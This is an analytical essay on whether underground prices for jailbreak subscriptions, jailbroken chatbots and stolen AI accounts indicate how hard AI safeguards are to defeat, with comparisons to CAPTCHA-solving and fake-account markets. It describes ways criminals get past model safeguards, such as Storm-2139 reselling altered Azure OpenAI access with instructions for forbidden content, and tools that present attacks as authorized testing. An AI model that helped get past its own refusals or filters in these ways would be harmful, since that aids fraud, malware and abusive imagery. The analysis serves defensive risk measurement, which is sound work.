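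A stolen API key leaves the model's own refusals in place, because the key determines who pays and does not change how the model responds to a request for malware, for example. Activity on criminal forums is indirect evidence of this. Sophos found keys and chatbots for sale on forums where members also trade advice on jailbreaking public models. Bitsight found that jailbreaking was still the biggest topic on the 16 forums it followed between February and August 2026, and that talk about it grew by about three quarters. If stolen keys removed refusals, people with such easy access to them would have less reason to discuss jailbreaking. However, the members who ask about jailbreaks may not be the ones who buy keys.

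Criminals can also do a lot with a model that still refuses harmful requests. Feick says that hacker crews mostly use the mainstream models as everyone else does, for research, translation, drafting emails and fixing scripts. A request to translate a polite email into German looks harmless even when the email is meant to defraud its recipient. A criminal who needs only this kind of help has to buy only access, so the price of access is close to the full cost of misuse. A customer who wants help with a pathogen would need a jailbreak as well as an account.

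Filters are less certain than refusals to apply to a stolen account, because they can depend on the account. Developers sometimes relax safeguards for customers they have vetted, such as security researchers, and a thief who steals one of those accounts gets the relaxed safeguards. Muncaster also notes that LLMjackers go past the public chatbot to the model behind it, which would avoid any screening that exists only in the chatbot. In both cases, stealing the account also gets the thief past the safeguard, so such an account ought to sell for more than an ordinary one.

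### Storm-2139

One group sold stolen access and a way past filters as a single product. Microsoft, which calls the group Storm-2139, sued its members in December 2024 and two months later named four of them, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, the group collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to enter AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft says the group then altered what the services could do and resold the access with instructions for producing forbidden content. Some members built the tools, others adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price, and the rest were buyers who used them to make, among other things, sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

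Unlike Jet Night, Storm-2139 meets the first premise, because its customers paid partly to defeat a safeguard on what the model produces. But they also paid for the stolen access itself, so an analyst would need the price of plain stolen access to estimate how much they paid for the bypass. If a group charged $40 a month for altered access, and plain stolen access to the same service cost $25, the analyst could attribute at most $15 to bypassing the filters. Some of that $15 would cover the software, the instructions and the extra accounts lost when customers request forbidden images.

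Even a reliable figure would apply only to image filters on that service at that time. Microsoft then cut off the group's access and strengthened its safeguards, so the same tools might have been worthless a week later.

Bitsight found a more recent product that is sold without model access. A seller on a restricted forum offers an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys, which the buyer has to supply. Pogorelec writes that this arrangement sidesteps the providers' safety training but doesn't explain how. Stolen keys alone could not do that. The tool may contain a jailbreak, or it may present its scans as authorized security testing, which models often agree to help with. If an analyst could establish which explanation is right, the tool's price would be more relevant to the model's refusals than the price of any stolen account, because it would exclude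 access and might include a jailbreak.

### What a replacement guarantee could reveal

Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer bans the account, as 龙 reports from the Hultquist interview. Any extra charge for that promise could be the most useful price in this market, because it should depend on how often developers ban accounts.

Let h be the share of accounts that the developer bans in a month, and c what it costs the seller to supply another. Out of 100 customers, 100 × h will ask for a replacement, which costs the seller 100 × h × c in total. Shared among all the customers, the guarantee adds about

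g = h × c

to the monthly price. If the developer bans a fifth of the accounts each month and a new one costs the seller $5, then g is $1, and an account that sells for $10 should cost $11 with the guarantee.

This is too low, because the developer can ban the replacement as well. If the risk of a ban is constant through the month and the same for every account, the average number of replacements per customer is −ln(1 − h) instead of h. The correction is small when bans are rare (0.22 replacements at h = 0.2), but at h = 0.8 the average is 1.61, so the simple formula gives only about half the true cost.

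An analyst can also work backward from the price of a guarantee to estimate how often the developer bans accounts. Suppose a seller lists the same account at $10 without a guarantee and $12 with one. If replacements cost $5 each, the $2 difference pays for 0.4 replacements a month, which implies that the developer bans about a third of accounts each month. If they cost $15, the share is only an eighth. Stolen credentials for AI accounts once sold for $15, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are selling stolen GenAI accounts on the Dark Web*, though a seller with its own supply would pay less than this retail price.

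The $2 figure may be more useful for a risk estimate than the ban rate, because it roughly measures what it costs to regain access after a ban. Clymer and colleagues' safety case measures the time this takes instead. An analyst can use the $2 figure without knowing h or c separately.

The same arithmetic gives an idea of what bans cost an operator like Kriminal's. As a hypothetical example, if one account serves 50 customers, the developer bans it every week and a replacement costs $15, the operator spends about $65 a month on replacements. That is $1.30 per customer, about a tenth of the $12.99 Kriminal charges for its cheapest paid plan. Frequent bans don't necessarily make a jailbroken chatbot expensive if many customers share each account.

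The difference between the two prices is also easier to interpret than either price alone. When a developer bans accounts faster, an account without a guarantee may sell for less because it won't last as long, and someone watching only that price could mistake better enforcement for worse. An account with a guarantee should become more expensive relative to one without, because the seller has to replace it more often.

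But several other things could change the size of the premium:

- Accounts fail for reasons other than bans. The owner may notice the theft and cancel the key, a free credit may run out, or a session may expire. Okta reports that some providers detect hijacked accounts, log the user out and remove the stored payment card, which protects the owner but need not involve any misuse of the model.
- A guarantee from an anonymous seller is worth only as much as the seller's word. Buyers who expect the seller to vanish won't pay much for it, however high the ban rate.
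- Sellers may use a guarantee to advertise their reliability and charge nothing extra, or charge a lot because they have few competitors.
- Many guarantees have limits. A seller who replaces an account only once, or only in the first week, will have lower costs than the formula predicts.
- Buyers with a guarantee can afford to be reckless, and those who expect a ban are the most likely to want one. Both would raise the premium above what the average account would justify.

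The average cost of a replacement guarantee can also differ greatly from the cost of serving the attacker that a risk estimate is about. For example, a seller might give 100 customers the same guarantee, of whom 95 do ordinary work and lose 5% of their accounts a month, while the other five make harmful requests and lose 80%. If each replacement costs $10, the guarantee costs the seller about $1.30 per customer on average, but about $16 for each of the five. If the seller charges everyone the same, the 95 ordinary customers pay most of the cost of replacing the other five's accounts.

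## How a price relates to a cost

The second premise of the argument from prices is that a jailbreak's price tracks the cost of defeating the safeguard. Security researchers proposed a similar idea for ordinary software in the early 2000s. Customers couldn't tell a secure program from an insecure one, so companies had little reason to spend money on security. If a company could show that its product cost $20,000 to break and a rival's cost $100, customers could compare the security of the two. However, the proposals relied on a particular kind of market, and the trade in jailbreaks works very differently.

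### Cost to break

Schechter (2002) defined a system's "cost to break" in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Cryptographers already estimated this for codes by calculating what an adversary would spend on the cheapest equipment that could break them. Schechter wanted to measure it for any software by offering people money for vulnerabilities.

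If a company pays $100 for a working attack on a rival's product, breaking that product costs at most $100, because a criminal could have bought the same attack for the same price. To put a lower bound on the cost of breaking its own product, the company offers a standing reward, fixes every reported flaw and waits for the reports to stop. If a $20,000 reward then goes unclaimed, presumably nobody can find a flaw for less than that. The encryption company RSA had already done something similar, offering rewards of up to $200,000 for breaking its keys.

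Schechter defines cost as discovery cost, but the argument for the upper bound uses what a criminal would pay, which is an acquisition cost. The two are nearly the same in the market Schechter had in mind, where the seller signs a confidentiality agreement and cannot sell the attack again, so a single payment has to cover the whole cost of finding it. Schechter notes in a footnote that a system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 only if the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. A seller with ten customers can spread the cost in the same way.

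Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, pointed out that Schechter's scheme is an auction with one buyer, the software company, and any number of sellers. The reward starts low and rises until somebody claims it. A tester who has found a flaw wants to wait for more money but gets nothing if someone else reports it first. Suppose the best-placed tester can find a flaw for $300 and the next best for $800. Waiting becomes increasingly risky for the first tester once the reward passes $800, so the price should end up fairly close to the cost. Ozment (2007), in *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, added that such a price corrects itself. A high reward attracts more people to search, and if it stays high anyway, the system is probably hard to break.

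Even in this favorable setting, Ozment thought the reward only approximated the cost. The reward also has to cover the tester's risk and the trouble of making a sale. Some users come across flaws by accident, at no cost, and testers could agree to hold back their reports until the reward grows.

Rainer Böhme compared several kinds of vulnerability market in 2005. The abstract of a talk by Böhme, in *Vulnerability markets*, describes the existing trade as "neither structured nor liquid". *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review by Anderson and Moore, explains one alternative, a pair of tradable contracts. The first pays a fixed sum if nobody finds a vulnerability in a program by a certain date, and the second pays if somebody does. If the first contract would pay $100 and sells for $70, traders think there is roughly a 70% chance that nobody will find a vulnerability by that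 date. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) quotes a passage in which Böhme rated these contracts highly as a timely indicator. But the contracts measure a probability, not a cost, and they need a public exchange with many traders and an agreed way to settle bets.

Anderson and Moore wrote that vulnerability markets would establish the cost of finding a vulnerability, which they called a "reasonable proxy" for the security of software. The jailbreak trade lacks most of the features that make this claim plausible. Sellers set the prices, many customers share one discovery, and no trusted third party checks what they get.

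### What a seller has to charge

Suppose a seller spends F to discover a jailbreak and then rents it out by subscription. Serving each buyer costs m a month, which covers model access, hosting and replacement accounts. N people subscribe at a monthly price p, and the jailbreak works for L months before the developer blocks it. The seller takes in pNL and spends F + mNL, so selling pays only if

pNL ≥ F + mNL

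Dividing both sides by NL gives the lowest price at which the business breaks even:

p ≥ m + F/(LN)

The last term is each buyer's monthly share of the discovery cost. F is an expected cost that includes failed searches, so if a search costs $2,000 and one in four succeeds, F is $8,000. Timm and colleagues estimate cost in the same way, counting what an attacker spends before the first success.

Here are two invented services:

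| | Small service | Large service |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery cost (F) | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Buyers (N) | 50 | 500 |
| Working life (L) | 2 months | 2 months |
| Serving cost per buyer (m) | $10 a month | $10 a month |
| Buyer's share of discovery cost | $50 a month | $50 a month |
| Lowest price that pays | $60 a month | $60 a month |

The second safeguard costs ten times as much to defeat as the first, but the two price lists are identical. We therefore cannot infer the discovery cost from the price alone.

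An analyst who also knows the number of buyers, the working life and the serving cost can turn the condition around:

F ≤ LN(p − m)

This is an upper limit on the discovery cost, because the seller may be charging more than the minimum. In the rough calculation earlier, about $6 of the $12.99 plan for Kriminal, the Grok-based chatbot, was left after model access and hosting. If all of that went toward finding the jailbreak, the same price could cover a discovery cost of $300 with 50 subscribers for one month, or $36,000 with 1,000 subscribers for six months.

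The limit also assumes that the business went as the seller planned. Once the seller has found the jailbreak, the $5,000 has been spent, and any price above $10 is better than nothing. If only 20 customers sign up and will pay only $30, the seller earns $800 over two months and loses $4,200. An analyst who applied the formula to this service would conclude that the jailbreak cost at most $800 to find. Hobbyists cause the same error when they search for fun and sell the result for whatever they can get.

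Having more customers can also shorten a jailbreak's working life, because each one gives the developer another chance to notice it. If each customer has a 1% chance per month of exposing the jailbreak, a service with 50 customers lasts two months on average and one with 500 lasts about six days. Each service then sells a total of about 100 monthly subscriptions, so the large one would have to charge $510 a month to recover its $50,000. If jailbreaks usually ended this way, prices would be better evidence of discovery costs, because the number of customers would no longer affect the price needed to recover them. But developers also find jailbreaks through their own testing and through public posts, and they retire old models for unrelated reasons.

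### Copying and exclusive sale

A rival who copies a working jailbreak has no discovery cost to recover and can profit at any price above m. If the small service charges $60, one copier can charge $30, another can charge $20, and the price falls toward $10. If the first copy appears after a month, the discoverer has recovered only $2,500 of the $5,000. A seller who expected this would have to charge $110 from the start, which gives customers more reason to look for a copy.

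A prompt sold as text has a serving cost close to zero, so copying pushes its price toward zero too, whether it took an afternoon or three months to find. The cheap prompts on sale in 2023 therefore don't show that the safeguards of the time were cheap for the first person to defeat.

In Ozment's auction, more competitors means more people searching for flaws, which pushes the price toward the discovery cost and makes it better evidence of that cost. But when competitors copy each other, adding more of them pushes the price toward the serving cost, so it is weaker evidence of the discovery cost. An analyst who sees many sellers and low prices therefore has to find out whether the sellers are searching for flaws or copying each other.

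Sellers can slow copying by running the jailbreak on their own server to hide it from customers, though Simonovich still got the Grok-based WormGPT to reveal its instructions. Publication hurts sellers more than copying does. *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* observes that information about a vulnerability is valuable only while few people know it, so its value can drop from extremely high to almost zero instantly. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, studied a Russian criminal market where the administrators stopped a vendor from selling a $3,000 exploit (a working method of using a vulnerability) because it was about to become public.

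In an exclusive sale, N equals one, so a customer who wants sole use of the $50,000 jailbreak for two months has to pay at least $50,020. The price is then an upper bound on what the seller expected to spend on discovery, as Schechter argued, and with enough competition between finders it may be close to that amount. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes the highest exploit prices as payments for "exclusive, working capability". In 2024, for example, the broker Crowdfense reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for previously unknown ways into an iPhone. Those offers are much closer to what Schechter had in mind than a chatbot subscription is.

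Buyers can't easily enforce exclusivity, though. Ozment worried that a tester could report a flaw to the software company, collect the reward and then sell the same flaw to criminals, who would still have some time to use it. Ozment's best suggestion was to hold back part of the reward if attacks appeared before the company released a fix. Someone who buys an "exclusive" jailbreak on a forum has even less protection. A cautious buyer will pay less because the seller might sell it again, and a dishonest seller can accept less because they plan to. Even an exclusive price can therefore be lower than the discovery cost.

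When several people buy the same exploit, the price of one copy can mislead an analyst about the cost of finding the flaw. Financial Cryptography suggested that the price of a vulnerability could measure the strength of a system's security, and gave $4,000 as the price of an exploit for a 2005 Windows flaw. But according to the antivirus company Kaspersky, two or three competing groups seemed to be selling that exploit. If two groups sold ten copies each, they took in $80,000, so the flaw could have cost more than $4,000 to find. It could also have cost less, since whoever found it may have done so in an afternoon.

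### Price changes unrelated to safeguards

The seller's condition gives only a minimum price, and how much more a seller can charge depends on the customers. The security researcher Charlie Miller sold a Linux exploit to one US government agency for $80,000 and turned down $10,000 for it from another, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026). The discovery cost was the same in both cases. *What Is a Bug Worth?* argues more generally that buyers are rarely paying for the bug itself. An agency that can use an exploit immediately against an important target has reason to pay more than one that already has three other exploits.

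The same can happen with a jailbroken chatbot. Suppose 500 people would pay $60 a month for it, and 200 of them would pay $120. If serving each user costs $10 a month, the seller's monthly profit is $25,000 at $60 and $22,000 at $120, so they charge $60. Then a new kind of fraud makes the chatbot more profitable to use, and 100 more of the 500 become willing to pay $120. Profit at that price rises to $33,000, so the seller doubles the price, even though the jailbreak is no harder to find than before.

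Competition from free models pushes prices down. If customers think a jailbroken commercial model is worth $60 a month more than the best free one, the seller can charge up to $60 a month. If a better free model shrinks that difference to $25, the seller has to lower the price, even if the commercial model's safeguards haven't changed. A service that already has a jailbreak will keep operating, because $25 still covers the $10 monthly cost of serving each customer. But with 50 customers for two months, it would earn only $1,500 toward the next jailbreak, so nobody would spend $5,000 looking for one. An analyst might then see prices fall and offers disappear, and wrongly conclude that the developer's safeguards had first weakened and then become unbeatable.

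Sellers also want payment for the risk of arrest. If a seller wants $2,000 a month for that risk, the small service has to charge each of its 50 customers another $40, which raises its minimum price to $100. The large service has 500 customers and needs only $4 more from each. After a well-publicized arrest, prices could therefore rise much more at small services than at large ones.

*Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005) lists four things that determine the risk to a system: the number of potential adversaries, their incentive to attack, the risk they run by attacking, and the time, effort and other resources that a successful attack takes. It calls only the last of these security strength. The first two affect how many people want a jailbreak and what they will pay for it. The third can affect both buyers and sellers.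 A price reflects all four, so an analyst interested only in security strength has to estimate the other three separately.

If somebody invents a better tool for finding jailbreaks, the discovery cost falls even though the developer has done nothing, and prices may fall with it. The lower price would correctly reflect that the safeguard has become cheaper to defeat. Ozment warned that new tools could quickly make an estimate of this kind obsolete.

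### What the price means to a buyer

The best defense of the argument from prices is that a risk estimate may not need the discovery cost. Clymer and colleagues' safety case depends on how much the safeguards delay a particular attacker. If a novice can rent a working jailbreak for $60, the safeguards delay them equally little whether finding it cost $5,000 or $50,000. The price is most of the novice's acquisition cost, and nobody needs to know the seller's margin, the number of other customers or how the seller got the jailbreak.

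The University of Innsbruck's *Measuring Return on Attack* project aims to use public exploit prices to estimate how an attacker's costs vary, and then to compare those costs with what the attacker stands to gain. A company could use that comparison to invest in security until attacking it is no longer profitable. Allodi's results suggest that attackers respond to prices, since more expensive exploits on the Russian market were less likely to appear in large-scale attacks.

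This defense works for an attacker who can buy something that already does what they need. Even then, the price leaves out the time and risk of buying. Allodi needed about six months to build a profile that the market's administrators would admit. If only half of all orders arrive, a buyer will spend $120 on average to get one $60 jailbreak.

Discovery cost matters again when the estimate is about the future. Suppose the developers of both models in the table add a layer of filtering that makes a jailbreak $20,000 more expensive to find. The small service now has to recover $25,000 from 50 customers, so its minimum price rises from $60 to $260, and it probably closes. The large service has to recover $70,000 from 500 customers, so its minimum price rises only from $60 to $80. Because the same improvement can raise buyers' acquisition costs by such different amounts, a developer can't predict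 from today's price alone whether it will be worth the money.

A genuine price, meaning one that somebody paid for a jailbreak that worked, therefore supports some bounds and not others:

| Quantity | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost for a buyer who can use the same offer | The price plus the buyer's own time, effort and risk | None, because the buyer may find something cheaper or free |
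| Discovery cost, shared jailbreak | LN(p − m), using the sales the seller expected | None, because the seller may have copied it or may be charging what customers will bear |
| Discovery cost, exclusive sale | The total paid, if the seller cannot sell it again | None, for the same reasons |

The bounds on discovery cost also hold only if the seller was motivated by profit. A lower bound would have to come from something like Schechter's unclaimed reward, where people had good reason to look and nobody succeeded.

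A low price is better evidence of a safeguard's strength than a high one. A safeguard won't stop an attacker with $500 for long if they can buy a working jailbreak for $60. If the only jailbreak on sale costs $5,000, the safeguard may be strong, or the seller may have rich customers and no competitors.

### Changes after a safeguard improves

Changes in price may be more useful than price levels, because some of the unknown quantities cancel out. Suppose a developer strengthens a filter, and the price of a subscription that gets past it rises from $60 to $85. After subtracting the $10 serving cost, each buyer's share of the discovery cost has risen from $50 to $75. If the number of buyers and the working life haven't changed, the discovery cost has risen by half, whatever those two numbers are. In the small service, it went from $5,000 to $7,500, and in the large one from $50,000 to $75,000.

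But several other things could raise the minimum price to $85:

- The serving cost might rise from $10 to $35, for example because the developer bans accounts faster.
- The working life might fall from two months to 40 days because the developer finds jailbreaks sooner.
- A third of the customers might leave, so that the rest have to pay more each.

The safeguards have still improved in the first two cases, so an analyst who only wants to know whether the upgrade made misuse more expensive can count those cases along with a higher discovery cost. The loss of customers is different because it may have nothing to do with the developer.

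The calculation also assumes that the seller charges about the minimum both before and after the change. A seller without competitors charges whatever brings in the most money, and that amount doesn't depend on what the jailbreak cost to find, since the money is already spent. If the next jailbreak costs twice as much to find, such a seller either pays for it and charges the same as before, or gives up. The improvement then reduces the number of offers without changing the prices of those that remain. Prices can even fall after an improvement, because customers will pay less for a jailbreak if the new filter makes it fail on half of all requests.

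An analyst can attribute a price change to a safeguard only if the product stays the same, including the model behind it and the share of requests it answers. Demand, the quality of free alternatives, the sellers' legal risk, and the amount of competition and copying must also stay roughly constant. Most of these change slowly, so it helps to study a short period around the known date of a safeguard change. But the period must be long enough for sellers to find a new jailbreak and set a new price, which may take weeks.

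In September 2019, the exploit broker Zerodium published a price list that valued Android exploits above iPhone exploits for the first time. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), a memo from the cybersecurity team for the EU's institutions, suggests that Android's security may have been improving relative to the iPhone's, but names the release of Android 10 as another likely cause. iTnews' *Android exploits now pay more than iOS ones* reports that Zerodium gave no reason, though its founder shared a news story claiming that iPhone exploits were flooding the market. A flood of exploits could mean that the iPhone had become easier to break into, or just that more people were trying.

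Zerodium's iPhone prices moved in opposite directions. For attacks through iMessage, Apple's messaging app, it halved its price to $500,000 if the victim had to click on something, but raised it from $1 million to $1.5 million if no click was needed. The average of the two prices stayed at $1 million, so any price comparison has to keep the product the same.

A second model whose safeguards did not change would make a useful comparison. If subscriptions based on the improved model rise from $60 to $85 while similar subscriptions based on the other rise from $60 to $70, something that affects the whole market probably explains $10 of the increase, and the analyst can attribute about $15 to the new filter. This estimate would be too low if customers left the improved model and bid up the price of the other one. It would mean little if the sellers had switched models without telling anyone,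 so the analyst would have to check which model each subscription used before and after the change.

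## Other illicit markets whose prices measured a defence

Criminals have paid to get past other online defenses for about twenty years, and researchers have sometimes recorded prices before and after a company changed its defenses. In some of these markets, the price rose and fell with the cost of defeating the defense. In others, it depended more on wages, what buyers could earn, or how many customers shared a tool. These differences suggest when an analyst can rely on the second premise, that a price tracks the cost of defeating a safeguard.

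### Paid CAPTCHA solving

A CAPTCHA is a test that people should pass easily and software should fail, such as reading distorted letters. Websites use CAPTCHAs to stop programs from opening accounts or posting spam in bulk, and many spammers pay people to solve them. The spammer's software sends the image to a solving service, a worker types the answer, and the service returns it, typically in about 14 seconds.

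Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, bought solutions from eight services, signed up as workers at two sites, and interviewed the owner of one service. The services charged $1 to $20 per thousand solutions. Wages had fallen from as much as $10 per thousand in 2007 to about $0.75, as employers competed on price and moved the work from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. The puzzles had become much cheaper to defeat without becoming thirteen times easier, so the price was good evidence of the cost of circumvention but poor evidence of the puzzles' difficulty.

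The price of solving a CAPTCHA rose when the puzzle took more work. In December 2009, Microsoft began using a CAPTCHA that asked people to pick out the cats from photos of cats and dogs. Five weeks later, one service offered to solve it for $4 per thousand, twice its usual price. Its answers took a median of 39 seconds, about 2.3 times as long as usual, so the price rose roughly in line with the labor. But the workers' pay didn't seem to double, so part of the increase was probably profit.

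Motoyama and colleagues also used the price to work out when a CAPTCHA makes spam unprofitable. An earlier study had estimated that spammers earn about $0.00001 per message. At $1 per thousand, one solved CAPTCHA costs $0.001, so a new email account has to send about 100 messages to cover that cost. If the email company usually closes such accounts sooner, the spammer loses money. Risk analysts would like to do a similar calculation with the price of a jailbreak.

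A seller can reuse software that solves CAPTCHAs but must pay human workers for each answer. If a program costs $10,000 to write and gets 30% of its answers right, it becomes cheaper than hiring people at $0.50 per thousand only after 20 million correct answers, or more than 65 million attempts. Websites could usually change their puzzles before then. The owner whom the researchers interviewed had tried such programs and found that they stopped working too quickly. Most of the trade in 2010 was therefore in human labor.

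One programmer asked researchers to pay $6,500 for a program that solves a popular CAPTCHA, and remained free to sell it to others. That price doesn't show what the program cost to write, because the number of other buyers is unknown. The price of a jailbreak subscription doesn't show what the jailbreak cost to develop, for the same reason.

By 2023, software had caught up. *How Secure is Your Website?* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared five services, one of which advertised that it used only software. That service charged less than the other four for every type of CAPTCHA and solved most types more than 80% of the time. Prices still rose with difficulty. The five services charged $0.40 to $1.39 per thousand for distorted text and $2 to $3.99 for FunCaptcha, whose puzzles require some reasoning. But three of the five, including the cheapest, failed on every FunCaptcha in the test,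 so paying the lowest listed price would not have defeated it.

Many websites have since replaced puzzles with checks that visitors never see. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen et al., 2026) tested seven solving services, which charged between $0.10 and $5 per thousand solves. The services got past all the puzzle-based defenses but succeeded only 23% of the time, on average, against reCaptcha v3, which scores each visit from signals such as browser and behavior. AI agents did much better against reCaptcha v3 when they used an established Google account in an ordinary Chrome browser. The same account and browser then worked for other agents and added no measurable cost per attempt.

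An attacker needs a trusted identity to get past this newer defense. That identity is reusable, and the price of a thousand solutions doesn't include it. An analyst who had followed solving prices since 2010 would have seen them stay at a few dollars or less while the main obstacle shifted from solving to having a trusted identity.

### Bulk Twitter accounts

Some sellers use solved CAPTCHAs, email addresses and internet connections to create fake social media accounts, which they then sell. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 121,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents per account, and each seller's prices stayed roughly stable. The researchers attribute the stability to how little Twitter was doing to stop the sellers.

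Comparing account prices gives an estimate of how much a single defense, email confirmation, added to the price. Accounts without a confirmed email address cost $30 per thousand on average, and accounts with one cost $47. Sellers on the same markets charged about $5 or $6 per thousand for email addresses, which would explain about a third of the $17 difference. Some of the rest probably covered the work of answering confirmation emails, but sellers who confirmed addresses may also have charged more for other reasons.

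Twitter then suspended an estimated 95% of the accounts that the 27 sellers had registered, including those still in stock. The researchers immediately ordered another 14,067 accounts from ten of the sellers. Prices had not risen appreciably, but 90% of the accounts were already suspended when they arrived. Two weeks later, the figure was 54%.

At 4 cents each, a thousand accounts cost $40. If only 10% work and the seller doesn't replace the rest, a thousand working accounts cost $400. At the 46% delivery rate two weeks later, they cost about $87. The buyer's cost per working account rose tenfold and then fell most of the way back, while list prices barely changed.

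The steady prices make more sense in light of the sellers' costs. Twitter had destroyed their stock but had not made new accounts more expensive to register. The price was therefore a reasonable guide to the cost of producing another account, but a very poor guide to what a buyer had to spend to get one that worked.

Stockpiling can also delay the effect of a new defense on prices. The median account was 31 days old when the researchers bought it, and one seller's accounts were typically almost a year old. If a company makes registration harder, sellers can keep offering accounts they made under the old rules, at the old price, until they run out.

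### Phone-verified Google accounts

Phone verification requires a new user to enter a code that the company sends by text message. It makes fake accounts much more expensive, because the seller needs access to a phone number. For *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts*, Thomas, Latskiv and colleagues (2014) bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and studied another 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse. Their conference slides, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, give prices of $85 to $500 per thousand accounts. All 2,217 accounts in the first batch worked, but Google disabled 68% of them within a month.

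The researchers tracked the public prices of 14 sellers for eight months, during which the market price fell by 30% to 40%. Sellers who charged more than $150 per thousand accounts kept their prices stable. Abusers had started to verify accounts with free internet phone numbers, which may explain the drop. Between October and January, accounts verified this way made up 60% to 80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled.

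In January, Google blocked many of the free numbers and limited others, including some from Indian and Indonesian phone companies, to one account each. Prices then returned to their earlier level. When the researchers bought a second batch in April, only 12% of the accounts used numbers from the most heavily abused carrier, down from 80%.

This is the best evidence from any of these markets that a price can follow the strength of a defense. The price fell when the defense weakened and recovered when Google repaired it, and phone records independently showed what had changed. But this was only one episode at one company, with no similar market for comparison. The slides recommend using prices as an "early warning of failing defenses". That seems about right, because someone who saw only the fall in price would have known to investigate, but not what to fix.

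The direction of the price change was much more informative than its size. SIM cards cost $140 to $420 per thousand on underground forums, and verification codes cost about $0.20 each, or $200 per thousand. With the free numbers, one solved CAPTCHA could eventually produce 25 accounts, so a thousand accounts needed 40 CAPTCHAs, which cost about 4 cents at $1 per thousand. Sellers who used this method cut their phone verification costs by more than 99%, but the market price of accounts fell by only about a third. Some sellers may have kept the savings as profit, while others still paid for real phones.

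Trend Micro's *Can You Rely on OTPs?* reports that newer services sell only the verification code a customer needs at registration. The price of a code is easier to interpret than the price of an account, because it doesn't cover solving the CAPTCHA, supplying an email address or registering the account.

### Software exploits

The Russian market that Allodi studied mostly sold exploits for vulnerabilities that were already public. The exploits cost between $150 and $8,000, at least as much as legitimate programs paid for comparable vulnerabilities. Expensive exploits were less common in large-scale attacks, perhaps because high prices deterred attackers. But sellers may also charge more for exploits that suit a few careful buyers, who would not have used them in large-scale attacks anyway.

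The market had several ways to reduce cheating. Most sellers used an escrow service, which holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive, and administrators punished swindlers. Buyers also asked for an exploit's CVE number, which identifies the vulnerability in a public catalog. A seller can't describe an exploit fully without giving it away, but the number lets the buyer look up which program is affected and what an attacker could do. In a sample of forum posts, five of the nine advertisements with CVE numbers showed signs of a sale, compared with one of the five that gave no description. The sample is small, but it fits the idea that buyers want something they can check. Jailbreak sellers don't seem to have a comparable catalog.

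Many customers rented exploit kits, which bundle several exploits, instead of buying single ones. Blackhole, once the leading kit, cost $700 for three months or $1,500 for a year. If a software company fixed one of the vulnerabilities that a kit used, the kit's other exploits could still work, so the seller had no immediate reason to change the price. The price therefore didn't measure how hard it was to attack any particular program.

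### The case for judging defenses by prices

Thomas, Huang and colleagues (2015) surveyed a decade of research on criminal markets in *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* and argued that prices on these markets reflect how well companies are fighting abuse. They reasoned that a spammer who buys accounts, solved CAPTCHAs and infected computers from specialists has to earn more than these cost, so technical barriers to bulk account creation are financial barriers. A defense therefore succeeds if it makes the whole business unprofitable, even if people can still get past it.

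Their main example is phone verification, which raised the price of a thousand Google accounts from roughly $30 to $500 before sellers found cheaper phone numbers. They also credit Google's later countermeasures with raising prices by 30% to 40%. That estimate is low if prices fully recovered from a fall of 30% to 40%, which would take a rise of 43% to 67%.

Besides price, the survey recommends tracking criminals' revenue, how easily they replace what a company takes away, and how long each product stays useful. The Twitter suspensions show why price alone is not enough, since prices hardly moved even though most of the accounts no longer worked.

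According to the survey, many offers are also scams or wildly overpriced, and researchers have trouble telling valid prices from inflated ones. Some prices also mostly reflect what the buyer can earn. Access to a thousand infected computers cost $100 to $180 in the United States and Britain, $20 to $160 in the rest of Europe, and less than $10 elsewhere. Criminals pay more for American computers because the credit card details and bank accounts on them are worth more, and presumably not because they are ten times harder to infect.

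### When a price was informative

Six conditions help distinguish informative prices in these markets from misleading ones. They are a rough guide, because they come from only a few markets and have not been tested.

Two of the conditions connect the price to the defense. First, the seller should have to defeat the defense again for each purchase, as when a person solves a CAPTCHA, rather than sell copies of one program. Second, defeating the defense should be the seller's main cost. If a thousand phone-verified accounts sell for $300 and the verification codes cost $200, a change in the cost of codes greatly affects what the seller must charge. If the codes cost $5, the same percentage change would barely affect the price.

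The remaining four conditions keep the price from drifting too far from that cost:

- Several sellers compete. One program for creating accounts came with a solving service that charged more than $20 per thousand. An independent programmer then wrote a plug-in for a rival service, which cut the cost by more than 90%.
- Buyers come back, which gives sellers a reason to deliver. At the solving service whose owner Motoyama and colleagues interviewed, just five to ten of the thousands of customers generated 75% of the traffic. Repeat trade doesn't prevent all cheating, though. One Twitter seller tried to sell the researchers the same 1,000 accounts three times.
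- The good is standard enough for buyers to compare offers. Even CAPTCHA solutions need some adjustment. If a service charges $2 per thousand and 70% of its answers are correct and arrive in time, a thousand usable answers cost $2.86.
- Buyers can check the good quickly. A website accepts or rejects a CAPTCHA answer within seconds. The buyer of an account can log in at once but can't see how soon the company will close it.

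### How jailbreaks and AI accounts compare

The table applies these conditions to the goods that AI traders sell. It separates stolen accounts from new ones that a seller has opened and verified through the AI company's phone or identity checks, because sellers obtain the two in very different ways.

| Condition | Jailbreak prompts | Unrestricted chatbots | Stolen AI accounts | New verified AI accounts |
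|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller must defeat the defense again for each purchase | No | No | No, the theft bypasses sign-up checks | Yes |
| Defense is the main cost | No | Probably not | No | Probably |
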